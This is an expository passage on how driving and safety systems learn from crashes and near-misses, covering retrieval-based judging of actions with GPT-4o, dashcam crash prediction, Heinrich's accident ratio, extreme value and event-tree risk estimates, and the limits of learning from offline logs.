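To compare two graphs, the system turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then adds up the similarities:

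S = Σ wₜ × simₜ

Here simₜ is the similarity of the best-matching descriptions of type t, such as the road or the obstacles, and the weights wₜ add up to 1. The weights affect which reports rank highest. Suppose the question is about swerving and there are four types with equal weights. A report from a nearly identical scene might score 0.9 on three types but only 0.3 on the action, because that driver braked instead, for a total of 0.75. A report of a swerve on a rather different road might score 0.9 on the action and 0.6 on the rest, for a total of 0.675. The system would rank the report about braking above the one about swerving.

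To judge a proposed action, the system adds it to the graph of the current scene and retrieves the closest cases. GPT-4o receives these cases, each marked as a crash or an ordinary drive, along with a camera image and a description of the scene. It then labels the action unsafe, safe or reasonable. "Safe" covers actions that are legal and physically safe but that a reasonable driver wouldn't choose, such as stopping for no reason.

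In a longer version, the model proposes alternative actions, then retrieves cases for each and rates it before returning to the original action. In one example, the original action was to nudge left in city traffic. The model first rated a temporary stop as safe. It then rated slowing briefly and arcing gently to the left as reasonable, and finally gave the nudge the same rating. Patrikar and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning, although the retrieved cases describe what happened to other drivers on other roads.

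### How the crash reports changed the verdicts

Human annotators labelled 1,275 scene-action pairs, 425 for each of the three labels. The table shows recall, the share of pairs with a given human label that the system labelled the same way.

| What GPT-4o received | Recall of reasonable actions | Recall of unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| The scene only | 24% | 72% |
| The scene and similar ordinary drives | 27% | 68% |
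| The scene, similar ordinary drives and similar crash reports | 53% | 50% |

GPT-4o alone was worse at recognising reasonable driving than random guessing, which would get 33% right. It labelled 37% of the reasonable actions unsafe. Adding ordinary drives barely helped and raised that error to 41%. Adding the crash reports let the system recognise about 110 more of the 425 reasonable actions, but it also missed about 75 more of the unsafe ones.

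Crash reports made the system less cautious, which seems odd. Patrikar and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that a model without examples of failure treats any departure from passive driving as dangerous, whereas crash reports show where the danger begins. They attribute the loss to the small size of the collection. Many of the unsafe actions that the system called safe came up when the retrieved reports did not resemble the scene. The system apparently treated the lack of a matching crash as weak evidence that the action was safe.

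The more complete the index is, the more the lack of a matching crash should count as evidence that an action is safe. Suppose a third of all actions are unsafe, as in this test, and the index contains a matching crash for 10% of the unsafe actions and none of the safe ones. Finding no match should then lower the probability of danger only from 33% to 31%. If the index covered 90% of the unsafe actions, finding no match should lower it to about 5%. The index has 1,400 reports to cover everything that can happen on a road, so its coverage is surely closer to 10% than to 90%.

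Patrikar and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to collect a larger and more varied set of reports. The second is to prompt the model to think through how the action could go wrong, instead of defaulting to "safe", whenever it finds no sufficiently similar precedent. The second looks more promising, because no collection will cover every situation and the similarity score already gives a way to detect a poor match.

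Missing precedents may not explain most of the errors, though. With crash reports in the index, the system labelled 50% of the unsafe actions correctly, 36% as reasonable and 14% as safe. So in most of its mistakes on unsafe actions, it judged a dangerous action to be what a sensible driver would do. Considering alternatives cut that 36% to 24%, while recall of reasonable actions stayed at 53% and recall of safe ones rose from 58% to 66%. The improvement is real but may be smaller than it looks, because an unsafe action relabelled from "reasonable" to "safe" still isn't flagged as unsafe.

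Giving the system access to both kinds of precedent raised its average recall over the reasonable and unsafe classes only from 48% to 51.5%. Retrieval mostly replaced refusals of reasonable actions with approvals of unsafe ones. That is worse for preventing irreversible harm, since refusing a reasonable action usually causes a delay of a few seconds, while approving an unsafe one can kill someone. Patrikar and colleagues present the system as an early exploration. They say it may be too slow to run in a moving car, and for now recommend it for finding difficult scenarios and auditing driving policies offline.

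GPT-4o is now an old model, and Patrikar and colleagues left comparing different models to later work. They expect better spatial reasoning to help, which is plausible because right of way and hidden vehicles are hard to judge from one image. But a model that judges scenes better may not drive better. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested four models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. Changing the meaning of that reasoning altered the path much less than blanking the camera images did. Such a model could write that swerving is unsafe and still swerve. Standard tests might not reveal this, because benchmarks that question models about traffic scenes typically grade the answers, not whether the models brake or yield more safely, as *Vision and Language* (2026) notes.

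### Predicting crashes from dashcam video

Dashcam video avoids several problems of written reports. It shows the scene from the driver's viewpoint, preserves the timing of events, and is recorded before anyone knows the outcome.

Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025) released 1,500 clips from the dashcam company Nexar, each about 40 seconds long, in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*. Nexar's cameras save video when they detect hard braking or sudden acceleration. They would probably have recorded the man who stopped half a metre short of the truck, a near-miss the police never heard about. The set contains 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 clips of normal driving. Collisions and near-collisions get the same label, on the grounds that both can lead to an accident.

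For each event, ten annotators marked the earliest moment an attentive driver could tell that something dangerous was about to happen. They often disagreed, so Moura and colleagues used the second-latest answer, which came 1.6 seconds before the event on average. The clips include only frontal events with cars or trucks, which leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) trained a network on such footage to estimate the probability that the filming car is about to crash. They found that, in three older datasets, between 40% and 92% of the accidents involved only other vehicles. A network trained on those datasets learns to warn of collisions that don't involve the filming car, such as one two lanes away.

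Later versions improved mainly because of more data. To build BADAS-2.0, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the Beep*) ran the first commercial version on millions of unlabelled drives and had people check the clips it scored as risky. This increased the training set from 40,000 to 178,500 videos. The first version's confident false alarms were especially useful as examples of scenes that look dangerous but are not. On Nexar's test, the false alarm rate fell from 10.9% to 4.6%.

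Even a 4.6% false-alarm rate could be too high. If one clip in 1,000 contained real danger, there would be about 46 false alarms for each real one. The rate is probably lower on quiet roads, since Nexar's "normal" clips also come from cameras that sensed a jolt. But Moura and colleagues point out that sudden braking can create new risks, so false alarms matter more if the car acts on them.

General-purpose models need special training for this task. The usual score is average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every dangerous clip above every harmless one and about 0.5 for random ranking on Nexar's balanced test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.538, and 0.706 after further training on driving videos, while BADAS-2.0 scored 0.940. Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *VLM-AutoDrive* that an NVIDIA model built for physical reasoning did not recognise a single collision, even though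 the clips showed the impact. After training on Nexar videos, its accuracy at distinguishing collisions, near-collisions and normal driving rose from 35% to 77%. One difficulty is that the decisive moment is often visible for less than half a second.

Earlier warnings are not always better. On Nexar's clips, two older academic methods raised the alarm an average of nine to ten seconds before the crash, when there was usually nothing to see yet. People trained in defensive driving would have reacted a median of 1.7 seconds before impact. Goldshmidt and colleagues regard the methods' early predictions as physically implausible and expect them to become false alarms on the road.

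In a test of 888 clips chosen to include rare hazards such as fog and cyclists, BADAS-2.0 gave a warning before 91.3% of events, but before only 78.9% of events involving animals. Its average warning time was 1.31 seconds. The smallest version of the network averaged 1.46 seconds but warned before only 85.5% of events. Its average was longer because it missed the hard cases, which tend to develop late and leave less time for a warning.

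### Predicting a crash and avoiding it

Whether a 1.31-second warning is enough depends on the car's speed. A car heading for a stationary obstacle at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, has to start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit. With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 100 km/h. A 1.31-second warning is therefore enough up to about 57 km/h, if the car brakes by itself without delay. At higher speeds, braking alone can't prevent the collision, and a collision probability doesn't indicate what else the car should do.

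Goldshmidt and colleagues acknowledge that BADAS-2.0 does not model which evasive action would remove the risk. They added a language model that recommends an action in a few words. Its recommendation matched the human-written label in 43.6% of test cases, up from 12.2% before training. A match required identical wording, so the match rate probably understates how often the advice was right.

*BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) provides the best evidence on the difference, because the same network both predicts crashes and plans a path. It predicts crashes very well, with an average precision of 0.949 on Nexar's test. To test its planning, the team cut videos of 100 real collisions and near-misses at the last moment when the driver could still have avoided the danger. The network was given the two seconds before the cut and proposed a path. A computer then replayed the scene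 for four seconds with the car on that path, and the plan failed if the car came within 0.3 metres of anyone, moved too far sideways or had to brake impossibly hard.

The team also paired 89 of the incidents with a harmless clip from earlier in the same video, before the hazard appeared. A system passes a pair if it avoids the danger in the incident clip and doesn't brake hard or swerve in the harmless one.

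| Who or what chose the path | Dangers avoided (of 100) | False reactions on harmless twins | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that always brakes hard | 98 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Recorded driver | 45 | 0% | 44.9% |
| Best competing planner | 19.5 | 9.7% | 18.2% |
| BADAS-3.0, imitating drivers | 25 | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| BADAS-3.0, choosing for safety | 46 | 13.5% | 39.3% |

Braking hard almost always works, partly because of where the team cut the clips, but a car that brakes hard at everything is useless. It is difficult to react at the last possible moment and only when necessary. The prediction benchmark does not test this, since its clips end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event, whatever the speed. At 100 km/h, a correct prediction at any of those points may come too late for braking to work.

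The last two rows of the table differ only in how the network chooses among the same six candidate paths. In the first, it imitates drivers by picking the path one would most likely have taken, so it also copies drivers who crashed. For the second, Goldshmidt and colleagues used about 9,100 clips with known paths for all road users. They computed which of the six candidates would have hit someone, and trained the network to choose, from those that hit nobody, the one closest to the driver's actual path. This nearly doubled the pass rate without adding false reactions.

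The extra training therefore supplied an estimate, missing from both police reports and raw video, of what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. In both that estimate and the test, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. A real oncoming driver who sees a car cross the centre line will often brake or steer away, which could turn a predicted collision into a near-miss or put that driver in someone else's path.

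## What near-misses reveal about catastrophes

Near-misses are appealing training data because they are common and nobody dies in them, so a machine can learn about fatal mistakes without making them. The University of Michigan's *Self-Driving Cars* (2026), for example, reports that training driving software on near-misses rather than just crashes made it safer. But people use "near-miss" for three different kinds of event, and a learner should draw a different lesson from each.

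### Recoveries, caught errors and lucky escapes

The man who stopped half a metre short of the truck met a hazard and recovered, so a record of his drive would pair a dangerous situation with an action that got him out of it. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) builds a driver-assistance system on such pairs, using crashes as examples of failed avoidance and near-crashes as examples of successful avoidance.

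A recovery should be judged separately from the driving that made it necessary. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a collision is right to do so, but he may have needed to only because he was following too closely. The Nexar data gives collisions and near-collisions the same label, which suits a program that predicts danger but doesn't show whether the driver braked in time.

A caught error is a mistake that a safeguard stops. If the colleague had corrected the morphine pump's setting before the drug started flowing, a learner that used only the patient's outcome would learn to treat the wrong setting as harmless. The setting is harmless only while somebody checks the pump, so the record has to include the check.

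In a lucky escape, chance prevents the harm rather than skill or a safeguard. A driver looking at his phone drifts over the centre line for three seconds and returns before the next car arrives. His driving was as dangerous as the same drift on a busier evening. Wright (2002) describes a railway equivalent in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*. If a train passes a red signal where the track layout rules out a collision, the official record lists the incident as having no potential for damage, although the same lapse at another signal could kill people.

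Each field tends to use "near-miss" for one kind of event. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, count an event as a near-crash only if somebody makes a rapid evasive manoeuvre, which includes recoveries but not the driver with the phone. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* defines a near-miss as an incident that does not reach the patient, which includes caught errors but not the morphine patient whom the team revived. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, use the term for events in which chance helped to avert failure. A result about one kind may therefore not hold for the others.

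### Heinrich's ratio

The usual argument for studying near-misses is that they are far more common than accidents and have the same causes. If so, we can find the causes of accidents by studying near-misses, and prevent accidents by removing those causes. Safety researchers call the assumption of shared causes the common cause hypothesis.

Both premises go back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated from insurance claims that out of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a disabling injury. Safety managers still draw this as a triangle, with the disabling injury at the top.

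Near-misses usually outnumber accidents, but the ratio depends on the work and on what people count. In 1976 Frank Bird, another insurance analyst, derived a ratio of 600 incidents without visible damage to each serious injury from about 1.75 million accident reports. A later German triangle had 70,000 near-accidents for each death. Guo and colleagues' driving data contain 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes, or 11 to 1. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reports that a larger American driving study recorded about 7,000 near-crashes and 2,000 crashes over 34.5 million miles, or only 3.5 to 1.

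Heinrich's evidence for common causes was weaker. He sorted about 50,000 accidents by cause and found that major, minor and no-injury accidents had much the same main causes. But Wright points out that he allowed only one cause per accident, apparently chose it himself, and did not report checking whether anyone else would choose the same one. Nobody can redo the analysis because the original data are unavailable. The 1980 edition of his book, written with two co-authors, rejects the idea and attributes severe and minor injuries to different causes.

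Much of the later debate has been about whether the ratio is stable. Wright argues that this doesn't matter, because a ratio contains no information about causes. Suppose a company has 300 harmless stumbles on its stairs and one electrocution in a year. Both increase with hours worked, so the ratio stays at 300 to 1 for decades. Better stairs would prevent the stumbles but not the electrocutions. The ratio can also change when the two kinds of event do share a cause. If texting causes both near-misses and fatal crashes, better airbags will prevent some of the deaths but none of the near-misses.

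Small and large accidents have not fallen at the same rate, which does count against the practical conclusion. Manuele (2008), in *Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, reports that between 1999 and 2003 American workers' compensation claims worth less than $2,000 fell by 34%, but those worth over $50,000 fell by only 7%. He concludes that serious injuries have different causes. They might have the same causes in different proportions, but either way, whatever prevented the small accidents did much less to prevent the large ones.

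Wright discusses a narrower hypothesis proposed by the safety researcher Andrew Hale. Hale found that nearly all the injuries that led to lost working time at a Dutch chemical plant came from things like walking around the site and using the stairs, which had little to do with the process that could cause an explosion. He therefore expected near-misses to share causes with serious accidents only if they could have been serious themselves, and only within the same type of work. This seems much more plausible than the original hypothesis.

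### Do near-misses and accidents have the same causes?

Wright tested the hypothesis at one British railway company. She collected 240 incidents, of which 17 had caused death or injury, 25 had caused only damage and 198 were near-misses. Of the near-misses, 106 came from CIRAS, a confidential, voluntary reporting scheme for railway staff. She coded every incident with the same list of 21 causes, such as lapses of attention, fatigue, poor training and bad equipment design, and assigned 750 codes in all. She then compared each cause's share of the codes across the three levels of harm.

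Only three causes differed significantly. Inadequate training, faulty procedures and mistakes from lack of knowledge each made up a larger share of the causes coded for deaths and injuries than of those coded for near-misses. Wright regards this as qualified support for the common cause hypothesis. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a Dutch study of trains passing red signals, found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near-misses.

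The British finding that 18 out of 21 causes matched is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 17 cases with deaths or injuries yielded only 78 codes and Wright used a strict threshold to account for her many comparisons. By a rough calculation, if a cause made up 20% of the codes for injuries and 10% of those for near-misses, her test would have missed the difference more than half the time.

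The three differences are also hard to interpret. All the injury cases came from formal inquiries, where a panel questioned witnesses and looked for underlying causes, whereas a CIRAS report is one person's account. Wright compared shares rather than totals because deeper investigations find more causes. But they probably also find different causes, since a panel is more likely than a driver to trace a mistake to poor training.

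In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional reportable event without an injury was associated with 8% higher odds of a death. Because bigger mines have more incidents and more deaths, they also adjusted for hours worked and other injuries, which reduced the figure to 2%. At that rate, ten more such events would correspond to about 22% higher odds.

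After the same adjustment, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, whether or not they led to lost working days. Events in which nobody got hurt were more informative. Yorio and Moore suggest this is because about 75% of them were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. This fits Hale's hypothesis, since a roof fall that hits nobody has more in common with a fatal roof fall than a sprained ankle does.

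The mining figures also depend on definitions. Mines had to report only certain kinds of no-injury event, so the database contains about 22,000 of them and nearly 149,000 non-fatal injuries, the reverse of the pattern in Heinrich's triangle. Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio, but they expect deaths to fall by an unknown amount if minor incidents do. They did not compare causes, however. A mine with weak rock or careless managers will have more near-misses and more deaths, so near-misses can be a sign of a dangerous mine even if preventing them would not make it safer.

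The construction study *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same* (2024) compared causes. A panel of safety experts reviewed 38 incidents without knowing how they had ended, and judged whether each of seven factors was present. The table covers five of those factors and gives the share of incidents in which each was present. A direct control is a physical safeguard that still works if somebody makes a mistake.

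| Factor | Serious or fatal injuries (13) | Near-misses that could have been serious (12) | Minor injuries (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adequate direct control | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Work plan missing or not followed | 92% | 75% | 23% |
| Workers failed to recognise the hazard | 92% | 92% | 54% |
| Workers had grown comfortable with the risk | 77% | 75% | 85% |
| Tools or other resources unavailable | 23% | 17% | 23% |

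Only the first two factors differed significantly between serious and minor injuries. None differed significantly between serious injuries and potentially serious near-misses, which the study presents as strong evidence that companies can learn about deaths from such near-misses.

That evidence is partly circular. The study defined a potentially serious near-miss as exposure to more than 1,500 joules of energy without a direct control, so all 12 lacked one by definition. (An 80-kilogram worker who falls 1.9 metres hits the ground with about that much energy.) Minor injuries had to involve less than 500 joules, so the comparison is largely between strong and weak hazards. With only 12 or 13 cases in each group, even a difference between 92% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

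The study's review of earlier work cites a finding by Linda Bellamy that helps reconcile these results. She compared Dutch accidents involving the same type of hazard and found that fatal and serious non-fatal accidents had the same causes, but in different proportions. In explosions, for example, ventilation had failed in 36% of fatal accidents and 13% of non-fatal ones. If near-misses follow this pattern, a learner could learn from them what can go wrong with a particular hazard, but it would misjudge how much each cause contributes to deaths.

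### How well near-crashes predict crashes

The best comparison of crashes and near-crashes on the road comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which people drive as usual in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The same system records crashes, near-crashes and ordinary driving. In the 100-Car study, which Guo and colleagues analysed, about 100 cars were each recorded for 12 to 13 months and covered some 2 million miles in total.

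Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. Each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes, so a driver with five more near-crashes than another would be expected to have about 2.8 times as many crashes. Crashes and near-crashes had a similar number of contributing factors, and no factor appeared only in crashes. Guo and colleagues conclude that near-crashes are a useful substitute when a study has too few crashes to analyse.

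Guo and colleagues also found that drivers took some evasive action in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. The researchers don't think this prevents them from using near-crashes to measure risk factors such as drowsiness or icy roads, because they don't count the driver's reaction as a risk factor. But a machine that has to choose what to do mainly needs to learn how to react.

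Some of this difference comes from how the study defines a near-crash. If a driver is asleep and no other road user takes evasive action, the event can be recorded only if it ends in a crash. The study doesn't count lucky escapes, such as a sleeping driver drifting harmlessly across an empty lane.

This may help explain why combining near-crashes with crashes consistently made risk factors look less dangerous than crashes alone did. In an invented example, drivers are drowsy in 2% of ordinary driving, 20% of crashes and only 5% of near-crashes, because drowsy drivers often react too late to avoid crashing. Calculated from crashes alone, drowsiness multiplies the odds of a crash by about 12. Pooling 68 crashes with 760 near-crashes reduces that to about 3. Guo and colleagues accept this bias in return for more precise estimates, and treat the pooled figure as a lower bound.

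Even if near-misses predict crashes, they may not predict deaths. The 100-Car study counts any contact that measurably transfers energy as a crash, at any speed, including a gentle bump in a car park. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* points out that near-crashes are hard to grade by severity because there is no impact, injury or damage to measure. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used human ratings of 2,000 near-crashes from the larger American study. It found near-crashes useful for studying moderate- and high-severity events, but left their validity for extreme crashes, which are the most likely to kill, to future research.

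### From near-misses to the probability of an accident

Even if near-misses and accidents share causes, a learner still needs the rate at which near-misses turn into accidents. One way to estimate this rate is to use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

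Traffic researchers apply it to conflicts, moments when two road users come dangerously close. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before they would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers put a minus sign in front of each time, so that higher values are more dangerous and a crash corresponds to zero or above. They then fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the conflicts and work out how much of it lies at zero or above:

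P(crash | conflict) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the time to collision below which an encounter counts as a conflict, σ measures how widely the conflicts spread beyond that threshold, and ξ determines how quickly the most extreme conflicts become rarer.

Suppose a camera at a junction records 500 conflicts in a week with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds, and no crashes. If the best fit is σ = 0.25 and ξ = −0.1, the probability that a conflict ends in a crash is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. At 26,000 conflicts a year, that gives an expected 2.7 crashes a year.

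The result is very sensitive to ξ, as the next table shows for the same junction with σ held fixed.

| ξ | Expected conflicts under 0.5 seconds in the week | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 6 | 21 |
| −0.10 | 3 | 2.7 |
| −0.15 | 1 | 0.006 (one in about 180 years) |

With 500 conflicts, the standard error of ξ is about 0.04, so the camera data could not reliably distinguish these three values, and a few very close calls determine most of the estimate. A real analysis would also adjust σ, which narrows the range somewhat.

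The method also assumes that conflicts and crashes lie on a single scale, with crashes at the extreme end, as *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) states explicitly. The assumption is reasonable if all drivers brake and some brake too late, but doubtful if a driver never looks up, because attentive drivers' close calls contain little information about how often that happens. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* used extreme value methods to check the 100-Car near-crashes for bias, and found a severe discrepancy in the rear-striking ones, where a car nearly hits the vehicle ahead.

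The other approach, an event tree, suits systems with several safeguards. An analyst starts from an error or breakdown, lists the safeguards that should stop it, and estimates how often each one fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used such trees since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take the failures in a real incident as given, then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. An incident counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

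The same method works for the morphine pump, illustrated here with invented probabilities. A second nurse misses 5% of wrong settings. If she misses one, there is a 10% chance that the alarm fails to bring help before the patient stops breathing. If he stops breathing, resuscitation fails 10% of the time. The probability that a wrong setting kills a patient is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000.

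The tree can also rank near-misses that ended equally well. If the second nurse catches the error, the event scores 1 in 2,000. If she misses it and the alarm brings help in time, it scores 1 in 100, because only two safeguards were left. If the patient stops breathing and the team revives him, it scores 1 in 10. A learner could use these scores in place of the recorded outcome, which is survival in all three cases.

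An event tree needs no deaths in the data, but it assumes somebody has thought of every route to harm and knows how the failures are related. Multiplying the three probabilities as above is correct only if the alarm is no more likely to fail when the nurse's check has failed. On a short-staffed night, the nurse may skip the check and nobody may answer the alarm. If the alarm fails half the time after a missed check, the risk of death rises to 1 in 400, five times the original estimate.

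### Reading a near-miss as a success

Suppose a second nurse catches a wrong pump setting on the first night of a new checking routine. The ward manager could conclude that the check works, or that nurses often set the pump wrongly and the check will one day miss a wrong setting. Both conclusions are reasonable, because catching an error requires both an error and a working check.

Whether she should worry more or less depends on what she knew before. Suppose she thought wrong settings happened on either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 shifts, and that the check caught either 90% or 99% of them, with every combination equally likely. After one caught error on the first shift, the probability of the higher error rate rises from 50% to 91% by Bayes' rule, while the probability that the check is the better one rises only from 50% to 52%. Her estimate of the risk of an uncaught error should therefore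 rise from about 3 to about 5 in 10,000 shifts. If she had already known the error rate exactly, she would have learned only about the check, and should have been slightly reassured.

People tend to find a near-miss reassuring even when luck saved them. Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose spacecraft project ended in success, failure, or a near-miss where chance prevented failure. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much higher than the one whose project failed. This is a form of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what the person knew at the time.

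In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Everyone got the same data on failures, but one group also got a paragraph of near-miss information, and that group made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating calculated risk, the statistical probability of failure, from felt risk, how dangerous the situation seems. They argue that a near-miss can lower felt risk without changing calculated risk.

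The effect of a near-miss depends on what people notice about it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, a study of why people are underprepared for familiar hazards such as hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that a near-miss made people less careful when it looked like a disaster that did not happen, and more careful when it contained clear signs of a disaster that almost happened. A report that reads "storm passed, no damage" may therefore encourage complacency, while mentioning that a tree fell just beside the house may prevent it.

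Near-misses can also mislead a learning program. Dead-end discovery penalises only death, so a driver who drifts into an empty oncoming lane gets the same score as one who stays in his own. Averaging over outcomes will correct this if the log also contains enough fatal drifts. Without any, the program has no evidence that drifting is dangerous, and more harmless drifts will only strengthen its estimate that drifting is safe.

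## Rare catastrophes and gaps in the data

A driving log can lack a fatal drift across the centre line for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The first is that the catastrophe may be a rare outcome. If drivers drifted many times but by chance never met another car, a longer log of the same kind would eventually show the danger.

The dangerous action may also be one that nobody in the records tried. If no driver behind a stopped truck ever steered onto the grass verge, more records of the same drivers won't show what happens there.

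Or the car may be in a new state, such as an icy bridge when every recorded drive took place in a desert city. The log then contains nothing about any action in that state. (The missing crash precedents that misled Patrikar and colleagues' system were a mixture of all three.)

### Rare outcomes

If a certain kind of crash happens once in a million trips, the chance that a million independent trips contain none is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%.

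To find out how much a clean record proves, take the highest risk p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events in n trips:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a million trips without a crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 3 in a million. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the death rate for human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. The rule also assumes that trips are independent and equally risky, so a million trips by 500 commuters on their usual routes are weaker evidence than a million independent trips.

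For a single action the bound is far looser, because n counts only the times somebody took that action. If drivers drifted on 1,000 of those million trips and nobody died, the risk of death per drift could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a policy that drifted on every trip would kill someone about once every 333 trips.

Rarity also interferes with training. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) defines the curse of rarity this way: safety-critical events are so rare, in situations with so many variables, that most data contain very little information about them. A neural network learns from small random batches of examples. The training program calculates how to change the network's parameters to improve the result on each example, then averages these changes across the batch. This average, called the gradient, gives the direction of the next adjustment.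 If one example in a million is safety-critical, only about one in 2,000 batches of 512 examples will contain one. The gradients from the other batches are mostly noise with respect to safety.

Liu and Feng measure rarity as r, where the probability of a critical example is 10^(−r). They prove that the variance of the usual gradient is at least 10^r times the variance of one that leaves out the ordinary examples. For one-in-a-million events, that factor is a million. The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that their individual contributions are typically as large as those of critical ones, which is most plausible early in training. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential, which is true in terms of r, but the factor is one divided by the event's probability, so an event that is ten times rarer makes it only ten times larger.

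Leaving out ordinary examples reduces noise, but somebody still has to decide which examples are critical and collect them. Liu and Feng warn in the 2022 version that crashes alone may not be enough. The set should also include near-misses, so that the gradient reflects both what to avoid and what worked. It should exclude the uneventful minutes before a crash.

Rare events are harder to learn from when the inputs are high-dimensional, meaning they have many variables. If a traffic situation had only 20 features with three possible values each, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations, and a thousand fatal crashes could cover at most a thousand of them. Even a small camera image has far more variables, with about 50,000 pixels. Neural networks normally handle such inputs by finding what many examples have in common, but rare events provide few examples. A few events might be enough when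 the inputs are simple, as with ten similar sepsis patients who all died after the same dose. According to Liu and Feng, standard remedies for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of ordinary to rare examples below 1,000 to 1, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to 1.

Better driving worsens the shortage, since a fleet that halves its crashes also halves the number it can learn from.

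### Untried actions and new states

A longer log will eventually include a rare outcome, but provably no amount of data will help with an action that was never tried.

Suppose the log records many drivers who came up behind a stopped truck and braked, and 10% of them died. None steered onto the verge. Two possible worlds are identical except for the verge. In one, it is firm, and steering onto it saves everybody. In the other, the grass hides a deep ditch, and steering onto it kills everybody.

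The probability of a particular log is a product of factors for the starting situation, for each action the drivers took, and for what followed:

P(log) = P(s₀) × Π [π_β(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

Here π_β is the behaviour policy. The two worlds differ only in what happens after someone steers onto the verge. Nobody did, so the factor for that outcome never appears, and every possible log has the same probability in both worlds. A learning program turns a log into a policy, so it will steer onto the verge with the same probability, q, in both worlds.

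No choice of q works well in both worlds. The avoidable risk of death is 0.1 × (1 − q) if the verge is firm and 0.9 × q if there is a ditch. Setting q = 0.1 limits the worst case, but it leaves an avoidable risk of 9% in either world, however many more records of braking the program has.

Economists would call this a failure of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains identification as the question of whether the data can be used to distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

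The proof applies only to a learner that has nothing but the log. A map that marks the ditch would supply the missing information. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours of practice, and they suggest that large language and vision models could supply similar general knowledge, though such models sometimes produce false information. Even an ordinary neural network has a built-in assumption that similar actions have similar results, so it will estimate the value of swerving onto the verge from the results of other swerves. That estimate may be good, but the log cannot confirm it.

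The same argument applies to every action in a state that is missing from the log. Training may not reveal the problem. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner never has to estimate the value of a state outside the log during training, but that its policy may well encounter such states when it is used.

### When one good policy is enough

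Between a fully recorded policy and a completely unrecorded one lie degrees of coverage. The standard measure is the concentrability coefficient. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of steps that a policy π spends in state s taking action a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the log with the same state and action. Then

C(π) = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states and actions

If braking behind a stopped vehicle makes up 1 in 10,000 steps of the log but 1 in 1,000 steps under a candidate policy, the ratio for that pair is 10. The coefficient is the largest such ratio. It equals 1 when the policy matches the log exactly, and it is infinite if the policy ever does something the log does not contain.

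Much of the earlier theory required a small coefficient for every possible policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most common notion of coverage in the field. The requirement is poorly suited to accident avoidance, because the log would need many examples of driving into oncoming traffic.

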